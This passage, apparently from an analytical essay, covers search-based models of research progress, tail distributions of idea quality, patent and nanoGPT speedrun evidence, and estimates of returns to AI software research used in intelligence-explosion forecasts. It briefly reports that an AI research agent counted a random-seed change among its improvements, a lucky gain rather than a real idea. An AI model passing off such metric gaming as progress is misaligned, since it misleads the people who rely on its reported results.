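Jones drops the assumption, used so far, that the number of draws grows in step with research effort. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and forty give about a trillion. In the model, each recipe is one draw, and research consists of adding ingredients and learning the quality of every recipe they make possible.

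With an exponential tail, the frontier is proportional to the logarithm of the number of draws. N ingredients give 2^N draws, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the frontier is proportional to the number of ingredients. It is 13.9 with twenty ingredients and 27.7 with forty. If N grows by 2% a year, so does the frontier, even though the tail is thin.

Jones credits the idea that combinations drive growth to the economists Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman, who both emphasised it in the 1990s. In Weitzman's model there are so many potential combinations that only people's ability to process them limits growth. Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar later built a model in which each combination of inputs is a draw. They added one new good per period, so N grew linearly and the number of combinations, 2^N, grew only at a constant exponential rate. Their model therefore still needed a Pareto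 tail. Jones removes that requirement by letting N grow exponentially, along with the number of researchers.

This doesn't work for every thin tail. In a second theorem, Jones shows that steady exponential growth requires the tail elasticity to rise in proportion to x^α, where x is quality, at least far out in the tail. The frontier then grows at the growth rate of N divided by α, which is 1 for the exponential distribution and 2 for the normal. The gamma and logistic distributions also meet this condition. With the lognormal, growth accelerates without limit because the tail is too thick for so many draws. With the Gompertz, the frontier rises only linearly.

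The combinatorial route therefore replaces the strict Pareto tail with a condition that is easier to accept, because many familiar distributions meet it. The lognormal does not, which is still a limitation, since recipe quality would be roughly lognormal if it were the product of many independent factors. For lognormal draws to produce steady growth, the number of draws must rise faster than exponentially but more slowly than 2^N.

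### What r measures when ideas are combinations

In the combinatorial model, r no longer equals λ/η. Jones assumes that new ingredients arrive at a rate proportional to R^λ N^φ. The exponent φ is positive if past work makes new ingredients easier to evaluate, and negative if it makes them harder. The frontier grows in proportion to N^(1/α), so N is proportional to Z^α. Substituting this into the equation for new ingredients gives another Jones law:

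dZ/dt = constant × R^λ Z^(1 − α(1−φ))

Here b = α(1 − φ) and r = λ/b. If λ = 1 and φ = 0, each researcher evaluates a fixed number of ingredients a year, and r is 1 for an exponential tail and 0.5 for a normal tail. When researchers test ideas one at a time, r falls towards zero for both distributions.

A constant r can thus arise in two ways. An r of 0.5 might mean that researchers test single ideas from a Pareto tail with an index of 2, or that they combine ingredients whose recipes follow a normal distribution. In the first case r measures how rare better ideas are, while in the second it measures how quickly their rarity increases with quality, along with any change in how hard ingredients are to evaluate. If φ were 0.5, the exponential tail would give an r of 2, which is enough for progress to accelerate even though no distribution has an infinite mean.

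We cannot use figures for total research and total progress to distinguish these cases, since both produce the same law of motion. The figures are also a weaker guide to the future than they seem, because what could change r depends on the case. In the Pareto case r changes only if the tail does, but in the combinatorial case it would also change if researchers could no longer evaluate all the new recipes that an ingredient makes possible.

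That last condition is hard to meet. A hundred ingredients allow more than 10^30 recipes, far too many for any research community to test one by one. Jones suggests that perhaps only the good recipes take time. The economist George Akerlof reportedly said of Romer's calculations that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. A cook can reject that recipe without making it. Chess grandmasters likewise pick strong moves from a rapidly growing number of possible lines. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher stays constant, so researchers could keep up if they could ignore everything else.

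The reply is reasonable for recipes that would obviously fail. But the best recipe may look unpromising until somebody tries it, and the mathematics assumes that researchers find the true best of all 2^N recipes. If they can only examine a number of recipes proportional to their effort, the model becomes ordinary search again, and the thin tail slows their progress.

### Many small ideas or a few large ones

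The two routes to a constant r require different numbers of records, or new best ideas. With a Pareto tail, as in Kortum's model, a constant flow of records is enough for steady growth. With a thin tail, the average improvement keeps shrinking relative to the frontier, so steady growth requires the flow of records to rise exponentially. If patents correspond to records, we can tell the two cases apart by counting patents over time.

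The counts in Jones support the rising flow. The United States granted about 390,000 patents in 2019, 52% of them to foreign inventors. Jones argues for counting both domestic and foreign patents, because a country grows from the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. In Kortum's model, the rise in total patents would have meant an eightfold increase in economic growth, which did not happen. Between 1950 and 1990, patenting increased in 121 of 129 classes of technology, and the exceptions were mostly declining or offshored industries such as leather and railways. Annual academic publications have grown by 3.3–4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

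Changes in patent law could account for some of this, since a patent from 2020 may represent a smaller idea than one from 1980. Jones therefore also looks at breakthrough patents, which Bryan Kelly and colleagues identified as those whose text differs from earlier patents but is similar to later ones. The number of breakthroughs rose more than twentyfold over about a century, but unevenly. It fell sharply during the Second World War, was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose steeply. Growth in income per person was much steadier. This is stronger evidence against a constant flow of large ideas than for any particular thin tail.

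Thin tails also shrink the reward for innovation, a problem the Pareto model does not have. Under an exponential tail, the expected gap between the best idea and the second best is a fixed absolute amount, so it shrinks as a percentage of the frontier as the frontier advances. A firm with the best idea can then charge only slightly more than its nearest competitor's costs. Jones shows that continued growth remains the best outcome for society, but concedes that markets, as usually modeled, would not deliver it.

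Economists still use thick tails to explain lasting growth in other settings. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models novices who learn by working with experts. Growth lasts if the initial distribution of expert skill has a thick tail, and the long-run growth rate depends on how thick that tail is and how many novices each expert employs. Without the thick tail, the economy would eventually run short of better experts to learn from, much as researchers run short of better ideas.

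### The choice of yardstick

r also depends on the scale used to measure quality, even when the tail and the number of draws are settled. Kortum notes that if the logarithm of efficiency has an exponential tail, efficiency has a Pareto tail. The same set of ideas can therefore have steadily falling returns on one scale and constant returns on another.

Ord (2026) gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of one player's strength to another's equals the odds that the first beats the second. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially.

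If every doubling of research added 100 Elo points, it would multiply strength by 1.78, so r measured in strength would be a constant 0.83. For the same programs and research, r measured in Elo would be 0.07 at a rating of 2,000 and 0.05 at 3,000, because 100 points are a smaller percentage of a higher rating.

Raising the scale to a power multiplies r by that power. If we measure technology by the square of efficiency, every doubling of efficiency counts as two doublings of technology, so r is twice as high. Moving the zero point also changes r. A normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 has an r of 0.03 after a thousand draws, whereas the one in the table, with a mean of 0, has an r of almost 0.1.

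Returns can even be made constant for any continuous distribution by rating each idea by the average number of further draws needed to beat it, which is 1/T(x). An idea scores above 100 only if it is among the best 1% of ideas, and above 1,000 only if it is among the best 0.1%. The ratings therefore have a Pareto tail with an index of 1, and r is exactly 1, even if the original distribution was normal or had an upper limit. This scale is useless for forecasting because it measures the work needed to surpass an idea, not what the idea can do. But it proves that whether returns are constant always depends partly on the scale used to rate ideas.

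An upper limit can disappear in the same way on scales that people do use. Suppose the ideas are methods for a task, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With more draws, the best success rate approaches 100% and the returns vanish. But the best method's average number of attempts between failures doubles whenever the number of draws doubles, so r is 1 on that scale. Ord observes that such a measure can go to infinity without anything strange happening, since it only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord adds that a popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that a system can complete, works somewhat like this.

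### Which units the threshold requires

The threshold of r = 1 for accelerating progress applies when we measure software by the number of AI researchers it can run on fixed hardware. If we instead measured it by the square of that number, r would be twice as high, but each doubling of the square would add only 41% to the research effort, so progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. Both measures give the same prediction as long as the threshold changes along with r.

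Ord finds a similar pattern for more general equations. The choice of measure can change whether progress counts as faster than exponential, but it doesn't change whether the model reaches infinity at a finite date, as long as unlimited growth in one measure implies unlimited growth in the other. This condition holds for a scale and its logarithm, but not for the success rate and the number of attempts between failures.

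Forecasters therefore need to convert what they can measure into an equivalent number of researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* defines a doubling of software as an improvement that speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies of the AI system on the same hardware. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. But developers can also use more efficient training to build a more capable system, which may be worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine learning experiments suggested that a doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought chose 2, which raised r from 1.4 to 2.8 before other adjustments.

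Under a model with a fixed distribution and no duplication, that step lowers the implied tail index from 0.71 to 0.36 without any new evidence about how rare good ideas are. Forethought calls the assumptions behind such conversions speculative. For r to stay constant on the final scale, the exchange rate between training efficiency and copies must also stay constant. If a doubling of training efficiency were equivalent to two doublings of copies today but only one later, r would fall from 2.8 back to 1.4, even if training efficiency kept responding to research as before.

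## How rare are exceptional ideas in practice?

In theory, the returns parameter depends on how quickly ideas get rarer as quality rises, but that rate can only be measured from data. The ideal dataset would list every idea that researchers in a field tried, including failures, with a score for each. Almost nobody keeps such a list, so economists mostly work with ideas that somebody thought worth patenting or publishing. The best public data on AI research covers ideas that set a record.

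### Counting valuable ideas

Counting ideas over time avoids the need to score them. Most counts have risen, which favours the combinatorial model over Kortum's. Jones reports that patents across 129 classes of technology grew by an average of 3.6% a year between 1950 and 1990, before changes in the law led to a much steeper increase.

Breakthrough patents quadrupled between 1900 and 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Computers and electronics account for a good part of the rise. Breakthroughs in that field grew by 9.1% a year from 1950 to 2002, while those in all other fields grew by 2.0%. But even 2.0% a year nearly triples the annual number of breakthroughs over the period, so the rise is not confined to one industry.

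In the simplest combinatorial model, patents grow in step with researchers. The 3.6% growth rate for patents matches the rate Kortum reported for American industrial researchers between 1957 and 1989. The match is weaker than it looks, because the patent figure includes foreign inventors and the researcher figure does not. Patents to American inventors alone grew little over those years.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues add in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* that patent counts also vary with the patent office's resources and that patents differ enormously in value. The breakthrough series addresses some of these objections. It poorly matches the steadier growth of incomes, which Jones attributes to long lags and poor measurement.

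With thin tails, the combinatorial model predicts that percentage differences in productivity between goods should shrink towards zero as technology advances, which fits badly with the large differences economists find between firms. A Pareto tail would preserve these differences. Jones accepts that the combinatorial model would need some other explanation for them.

There is better evidence that researchers combine old ingredients. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the standard chemical units that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% contained a group that no earlier drug had used. The share of new combinations rose over time. This supports Jones's account of where ideas come from, at least for anti-allergic drugs, but we can't tell from a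 drug's ingredients how thick the tail of drug quality is.

### What patents are worth

Studies of the value of inventions find that a small minority earns most of the money. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of inventions and found that the most valuable tenth of each earned between 48% and 93% of the set's total return.

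Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The Size Distribution of Innovations Revisited*, estimated tail indices for patent citations and financial returns. Most of each distribution looked lognormal, but the upper tails looked closer to Pareto. The index was roughly 3 to 5 for citations and below 1 for financial returns. If these were tails of idea quality, and researchers drew independently from one fixed distribution, citations would imply an r of 0.2 to 0.33 and financial returns an r above 1. The estimate can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which of these two reasonable measures of a patent's importance is used.

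Neither a patent's financial value nor its citation count is close to quality as defined in the search models. Financial value depends on the size of the patent's market and on what competitors offer, and citation counts depend on when people started recording citations. Kogan and colleagues point out that Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent has only one citation in Google's database.

One study estimates the value of patents from stock prices. For patents granted to listed American companies between 1926 and 2010, it takes the company's share return over the three days from the grant, minus the market's return, and multiplies it by the company's total market value. These estimates predict how many citations a patent later receives. The distribution of total innovation by company is extremely fat-tailed, with a few large companies contributing far more than the rest.

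Much of that tail may not come from ideas. Share prices move for many reasons, and Kogan and colleagues estimate that patent news accounts for only about 3% of the variance in these three-day returns, so their refined measure heavily discounts price movements. By their formula, an extremely high three-day return (three standard deviations above zero) raises a patent's estimated value by only 28% compared with no movement. A patent granted to a company a thousand times larger, with equally volatile shares, gets an estimate about a thousand times higher. The largest values must therefore depend heavily on company size.

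When a study pools fields that differ widely in scale, the combined sample can also have a thick tail, even if ideas have a thin tail within each field.

### Why samples rarely settle the shape

Telling a lognormal tail from a Pareto tail takes a lot of data. Statisticians often estimate the tail index with the Hill estimator. They choose a cutoff, take the logarithm of the ratio between each value above it and the cutoff, average these logarithms and divide 1 by the average. Apart from chance, the estimate is the same at every cutoff if the tail is Pareto, but it rises with the cutoff if the tail is lognormal, because a lognormal tail gets thinner at higher values.

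Suppose patent quality is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the expected estimate at three cutoffs, with approximate standard errors for a small and a large sample.

| Patents used | Expected estimate | Standard error, 1,000 patents | Standard error, 100,000 patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Top 1% | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.81 | too few to estimate | 0.18 |

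With 1,000 patents, the estimates at the first two cutoffs differ by less than one standard error, so the data look consistent with a Pareto tail. The difference is clear with 100,000 patents. Citation datasets can be that large, but surveys of financial value are rarely close to that size.

A forecaster with the small sample would estimate the index at 1.06 and r at 0.95, just under the threshold of 1, and would have no reason to expect a change. But r would fall to 0.59 after a thousand draws and 0.32 after a billion. The sample has too few exceptional ideas to reveal this decline.

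### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity without considering the distribution of ideas. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity fell in almost everything they examined. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

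Many people read these results as proof of steeply diminishing returns. But falling research productivity is what every search model predicts, including one with a Pareto tail and a constant r. What matters for r is how much technology improved while research productivity fell. In the Jones law of motion with no duplication, research productivity is proportional to A^(−b), and r is 1/b:

- Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 4.2 halvings. That gives b = 4.2/21, or 0.2, and an r of about 5.
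- If productivity in the whole economy grows by about 1.5% a year, it rises by 0.28 of a doubling in the 13 years that research productivity takes to halve. That gives b = 1/0.28, or about 3.6, and an r of about 0.3.

Chip research therefore had very high returns even as its productivity fell sharply. Progress in chips is also hard to explain as a search of one fixed distribution of ideas. An r of 5 would require a tail index of 0.2, at which the median new record is 32 times better than the old one, and chips have never improved in steps that large.

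The 2025 essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* takes the opposing view, and the evidence for it concerns patents. According to Teng, Teresa Fort and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers' output of patents has risen, but a given amount of patenting now leads to less growth. They conclude that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find.

The two findings are compatible. Bloom and colleagues measured growth per researcher, and Fort and colleagues split it into patents per researcher and growth per patent. The dispute is over why growth per patent fell. Companies may have become worse at turning inventions into output, changes in the law may have encouraged people to patent smaller inventions, or the inventions themselves may have become smaller improvements, as expected if the distribution of ideas has a thin tail. Only the last explanation concerns that distribution, and totals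 of patents and growth are not enough to distinguish it from the other two. In Teng's drug data, new ingredients have become rarer while new combinations of old ones have continued to appear, which suggests a mixed answer for at least one industry.

### Record sizes in the nanoGPT speedrun

AI research offers a cleaner way to measure the size of improvements. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to see who can most quickly train a small language model, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a fixed prediction error on unseen web text. Record holders publish their code for others to build on. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By June the record was 79.7 seconds, and Wang (2026) reports that an automated research system from the company Recursive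 then cut it to 77.34 seconds, which is 35 times as fast as the first entry.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from needing less computation. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to other causes, so training speed is a fair measure of software efficiency for this one small task.

With a Pareto tail, a new record should cut the time by the same percentage on average, whether the old record was 45 minutes or 2 minutes. The table compares this prediction with the times listed in the contest's repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), and METR's figure for record 77. The third row starts at a slightly higher time than the second row ends because the organisers changed the timing rules and re-timed record 21.

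| Records | Period | Time in minutes | Median cut | Average cut | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | June to November 2024 | 45 to 7.2 | 12% | 17% | 32% |
| 12–21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 7.2 to 2.93 | 6% | 9% | 30% |
| 22–31 | May to September 2025 | 3.01 to 2.66 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 32–41 | September to October 2025 | 2.66 to 2.35 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 42–77 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | – | 1.4% | – |

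The number of records rules out the simplest search model. If each entry were an independent draw and only the best survived, we would expect 77 records to take about 10^33 draws. Contestants instead keep earlier improvements and add to them. The speedrun is therefore more like Kortum's whole economy than like one good in it, because each part of the program has its own frontier. If every part had a Pareto tail, the average percentage cut in training time would still be constant, as long as each part kept its share of that time.

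The average cut fell about elevenfold between the first 20 improvements and the next 20. If all 40 had come from the same Pareto tail, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Yet the average then held steady for 56 records, while the training speed more than doubled. An exponential tail doesn't fit this later stretch well. It would mean a constant absolute gain in speed, so the average cut should have shrunk from 1.3% in the third row to about 0.8% in the last.

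### What could explain the fall and the plateau

The early contestants started from a plain program and mostly added techniques that other researchers had already found and tested. METR classified each record by the origin of its idea and found only one invention among the first 20, a training algorithm called Muon. Ideas imported unchanged account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for a threefold one and inventions for a 1.6-fold one. People who import techniques will usually try the most promising first, so the gains would start large and then shrink, whatever the shape of the tail. Some entries also combined several techniques, such as the fifth record, which used four and cut the time by 32%.

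The pattern is similar for inventions alone, though the sample is small. Muon, an early invention, cut the time by 21%. About a third of the later records, or 19, were inventions, and METR's totals imply that they cut the time by an average of 1% to 1.5% each. Catching up can't explain that drop, but a single early invention is a weak basis for comparison, and Muon may have been an unusually good idea. Developers have since used it in large models such as Kimi K2.

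Measurement limits may partly explain the plateau. Two training runs with identical code end with slightly different errors, and a contestant must show that an entry reaches the target on average. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) is a student's account of setting a record with two classmates at Yale. The group could not reliably detect changes in error smaller than about 0.0014. In their tests, training for 30 fewer steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the error by 0.00375. At that rate, the smallest detectable change in error would correspond to about 0.6 seconds, or 0.8% of the training time.

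Confirming a small gain takes many repeated runs, so many small gains probably never enter the list, though some records did improve the time by as little as 0.2%. The average recorded improvement could therefore have stayed near 1% even if typical improvements had kept shrinking below that.

In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a leading contestant lists 16 improvements from the summer and autumn of 2025 and estimates how many seconds each saved. The best four account for half of the 28 seconds saved. These gains are less concentrated than the returns to patents, where the top tenth earned at least 48% of the total. But the estimates are approximate, and the list leaves out ideas that failed.

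### How much effort the records took

The same contestant's account is a reason not to read too much into slowdowns, because progress in the contest had slowed at least partly because fewer people were trying. The record had stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and one reader commented that the contest had seemed saturated. Over the next three months, most of the improvements came from this contestant, who had no job in AI and worked on the problem in spare time.

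The pace then rose, with contestants setting 20 records in the five months to late October 2025 and 36 in the following five. Thin tails and combinatorial draws would produce a rising flow of small improvements like this, but more people (and some AI systems) may also have been competing. METR lists four records credited jointly to an AI system and a person. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put the improvements from two of these at about 1.2% and 0.9%, close to the average for the time.

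We cannot calculate r from the records without knowing how many ideas were tried. Training speed rose by a factor of 2.1 between record 21 and record 77. If the total number of ideas tried since the start of the contest doubled over that period, r was about 1.1. If it rose tenfold, r was 0.32, and if it rose a hundredfold, 0.16. The public list would be the same in all three cases because it leaves out failed ideas, a problem METR calls survivorship bias.

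### The ideas that failed

A few projects have reported their failures. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy started a project called autoresearch, in which an AI agent tried to improve the training of a small language model. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes over about two days and kept about 20, which together reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by about 11%. So about 3% of the changes worked, and those reduced training time by an average of about 0.6% each.

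Karpathy described the adjustments as real, and they carried over to a larger project. But the agent's improvements included changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random elements of a training run. A different seed can improve one result by luck but isn't a research idea, so the true success rate may be a little lower.

The Yale group's success rate was similar. They tried a couple of dozen changes to the speedrun code, most of which made it worse, and ended with one improvement that took the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. Several good ideas failed because they didn't suit the speedrun. New training algorithms needed more steps to warm up than the whole run contained, and changes that saved computation lost the gain because the code had to be recompiled. The group concluded that an addition only has to improve the code, while a replacement has to beat a component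 that others have tuned for months.

These figures give the success rate at one point in a search. To estimate a tail, we would need to know the size of every effect and whether large effects became rarer at the same rate as the search went on. Automated experiments could provide this data. The AI company Prime Intellect let two AI agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps, and published the logs. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents used about 10,000 runs, and the better one finished at 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Most runs repeated or fine-tuned earlier ideas, so this 2% gain came from far fewer than 10,000 draws and does not by itself show that the tail is very thin. When the company required the agents to propose only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

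Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later experiment with 153 attempts by 18 AI models without internet access. The best attempt cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, against a human record of 2,600, and no attempt produced a fundamentally new method. The best attempt saved 280 steps in the first day and 284 in the next 7.7 days. Its returns diminished, and the typical decline may have been steeper, because the company continued only the most promising attempts beyond the first day.

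The remaining ideas are also harder for some searchers to find than for others. After Karpathy's experiment, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported a further 1.3-fold speedup over the best previous result on a task of the same name. Its speedrun record of 77.34 seconds cut the previous record by 3%, about twice the recent average.

Even a full log of failures could make exceptional ideas look rarer than they are, because some good ideas would be recorded as failures. Prime Intellect found that weaker models often dismissed a whole family of ideas after one noisy run or a bug in their own code. One model rejected a useful technique twice because of its own errors. Stronger models went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and some of those ideas then set records.

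## What returns have been measured for AI research?

The speedrun records show the size of each improvement but not the number of ideas behind it. Estimates for AI research as a whole also lack a count of ideas, so forecasters count researchers, papers or staff instead. They compare the growth of that count with the growth of software efficiency, and the ratio is their estimate of r.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

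Dividing the Jones law of motion by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, δ R^λ A^(−b). If that rate is constant, R^λ must be growing exactly as fast as A^b. With g_A for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R for that of research effort:

1. λ × g_R = b × g_A
2. r = λ/b = g_A / g_R

Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved about every 9 months, while the number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with about 1.45 doublings of training efficiency.

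The calculation is popular where data are scarce because it requires only two averages. But it assumes steady growth, so it cannot be used to test whether r is constant.

It is also hard to estimate λ and b separately from two series that both grow steadily. *Estimating Idea Production* found that American productivity and research input rose so closely together between 1948 and 2014 that 66 annual observations are worth only about three for separating the two exponents. The estimate of r was 0.25, but the data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research input had no effect on productivity.

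### Chess and four other fields

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so the number of tests per day is a fairly direct measure of how many ideas they try. Researchers combined these counts with 255 measurements of the program's strength, treating every 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. Fitting the full law of motion gave a λ of 0.39, a b of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates of returns differ because Stockfish had not settled into steady growth. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so much of the observed progress is temporary under the fitted model.

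Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than the other fields because the chess data are the best. Its estimate of r is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the error is large enough that the true value could be above it. Developers may also test more when improvements look easy to find, which would bias the estimate in an unknown direction.

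For four other fields, the authors had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. They measured research input by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started from a wide range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and narrowed it with the single observation from each field.

| Field | Growth of efficiency | Period | Simple ratio | Central estimate of r | Range |
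|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | doubles in 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles in 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | doubles in 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubles in 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

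(The range for chess is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the standard error. The others are 90% intervals.)

Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error. SAT solving is the search for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. The last two are long-established branches of computer science, and it is unclear how much we can learn from them about modern AI.

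Only the SAT interval lies entirely above 1, and its growth rate was estimated the least directly of the five. The authors derived it from a published statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much to SAT solving as hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.

The figures also concern different kinds of efficiency: the vision figure is about the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure is about the amount of experience a system needs to learn a task. The threshold of 1 doesn't apply to either quantity.

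Economic models often need a single number, which can hide this spread. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 1.25 as the typical return for software. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the exponent b but keeps b constant within each run.

### From 1.4 to 4 and back to 1.2

In March 2025, Forethought combined the vision estimate with other evidence and guessed that r was between 1 and 4. This evidence included a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm's efficiency improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought advised treating this figure with particular caution. After allowing for a fixed stock of hardware, it lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2.

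Forethought's August 2025 report replaced the range with a sequence of adjustments, starting from computer vision:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Developers can use efficient training to build more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques add further gains | 4 |
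| Reduce by a quarter | Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 compares two estimates of progress in image recognition. In one, efficiency doubles every 9 months. In the other, which holds performance fixed, it doubles every 16 months. Most of the other factors are judgements. Forethought gave little evidence for the exact size of the 1.45 or of the one-quarter reduction for experiments, but both matter to the result. Without the 1.45, the result crosses the threshold, falling to about 0.8, and without the reduction it rises well above the threshold, to about 1.6.

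The authors divided and multiplied the median by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. This percentage follows from the choice of range, so it is best read as a summary of their judgement.

Only the last adjustment lets r change over time. Forethought assumed that software could become about ten billion times more efficient before reaching its limits, and that r would fall by 0.17 with every tenfold improvement until it reached zero. Forethought expected about three tenfold improvements by 2030. It added this decline because returns in most fields diminish faster than in software, but nobody has observed such a decline in the data.

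### Efficiency and capability measured separately

The most recent estimate avoids several of these conversions. Tadepalli's October 2026 model divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI systems can do and others that only humans can do. The tasks complement one another, so slow progress on some eventually limits the gains from rapid progress on the rest. Better technology raises AI output per unit of computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

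Both effects have constant elasticities, so a 1% improvement in technology raises output by one fixed percentage and cuts the human-only share by another, however advanced the technology already is. Tadepalli states this assumption and calls it particularly important for the range of tasks that AI can do. The assumption serves the same purpose as a constant r in the simpler models.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by one of 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies rising 2.4-fold. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates:

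| Evidence on efficiency | Weight | Growth rate | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computation for training language models to a fixed performance | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computation for training image classifiers | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of computation | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

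To account for uncertainty in both growth rates, Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times, and 95% of the resulting returns lay between 0.45 and 2.52. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while the figures on running costs, which have the most weight, cover April 2024 to November 2025.

The return for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, is higher at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli calculated it from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. Converting these lengths into a share of research requires knowing how common long tasks are. Tadepalli assumed that task lengths have a Pareto tail, so each doubling of the length AI can manage automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, about 60%.

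There is some evidence against that assumption. The estimated tail index rises from 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour to 0.73 for those longer than two hours and 1.31 for those longer than four. Tadepalli used 1.31. A lognormal distribution would produce this rise, but it could also come from the sample, which contains only 15 tasks above four hours and none above 18.5. Using 0.52 would lower the capability return to about 1.4. If task lengths are lognormal, however, the return would rise as AI systems managed longer tasks, because very long tasks would be rarer than the Pareto tail implies.

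Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the random draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak for a precise figure. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, and knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

### Problems with the inputs and outputs

The strongest criticism of these estimates comes from Ho and Whitfill, who have produced some themselves. In their 2025 essay *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, they estimated an r of 1.89 for language models (with a range of 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision, but argued that the data behind such figures are weaker than most people realise.

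It is hard to decide whose research to count. The language model estimate uses the number of papers on language processing with deep learning. But the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Leaving out all vision papers therefore omits research that mattered, but counting them all would add a great deal of irrelevant work.

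Counting staff at AI companies has the same problem, because these companies also use ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r.

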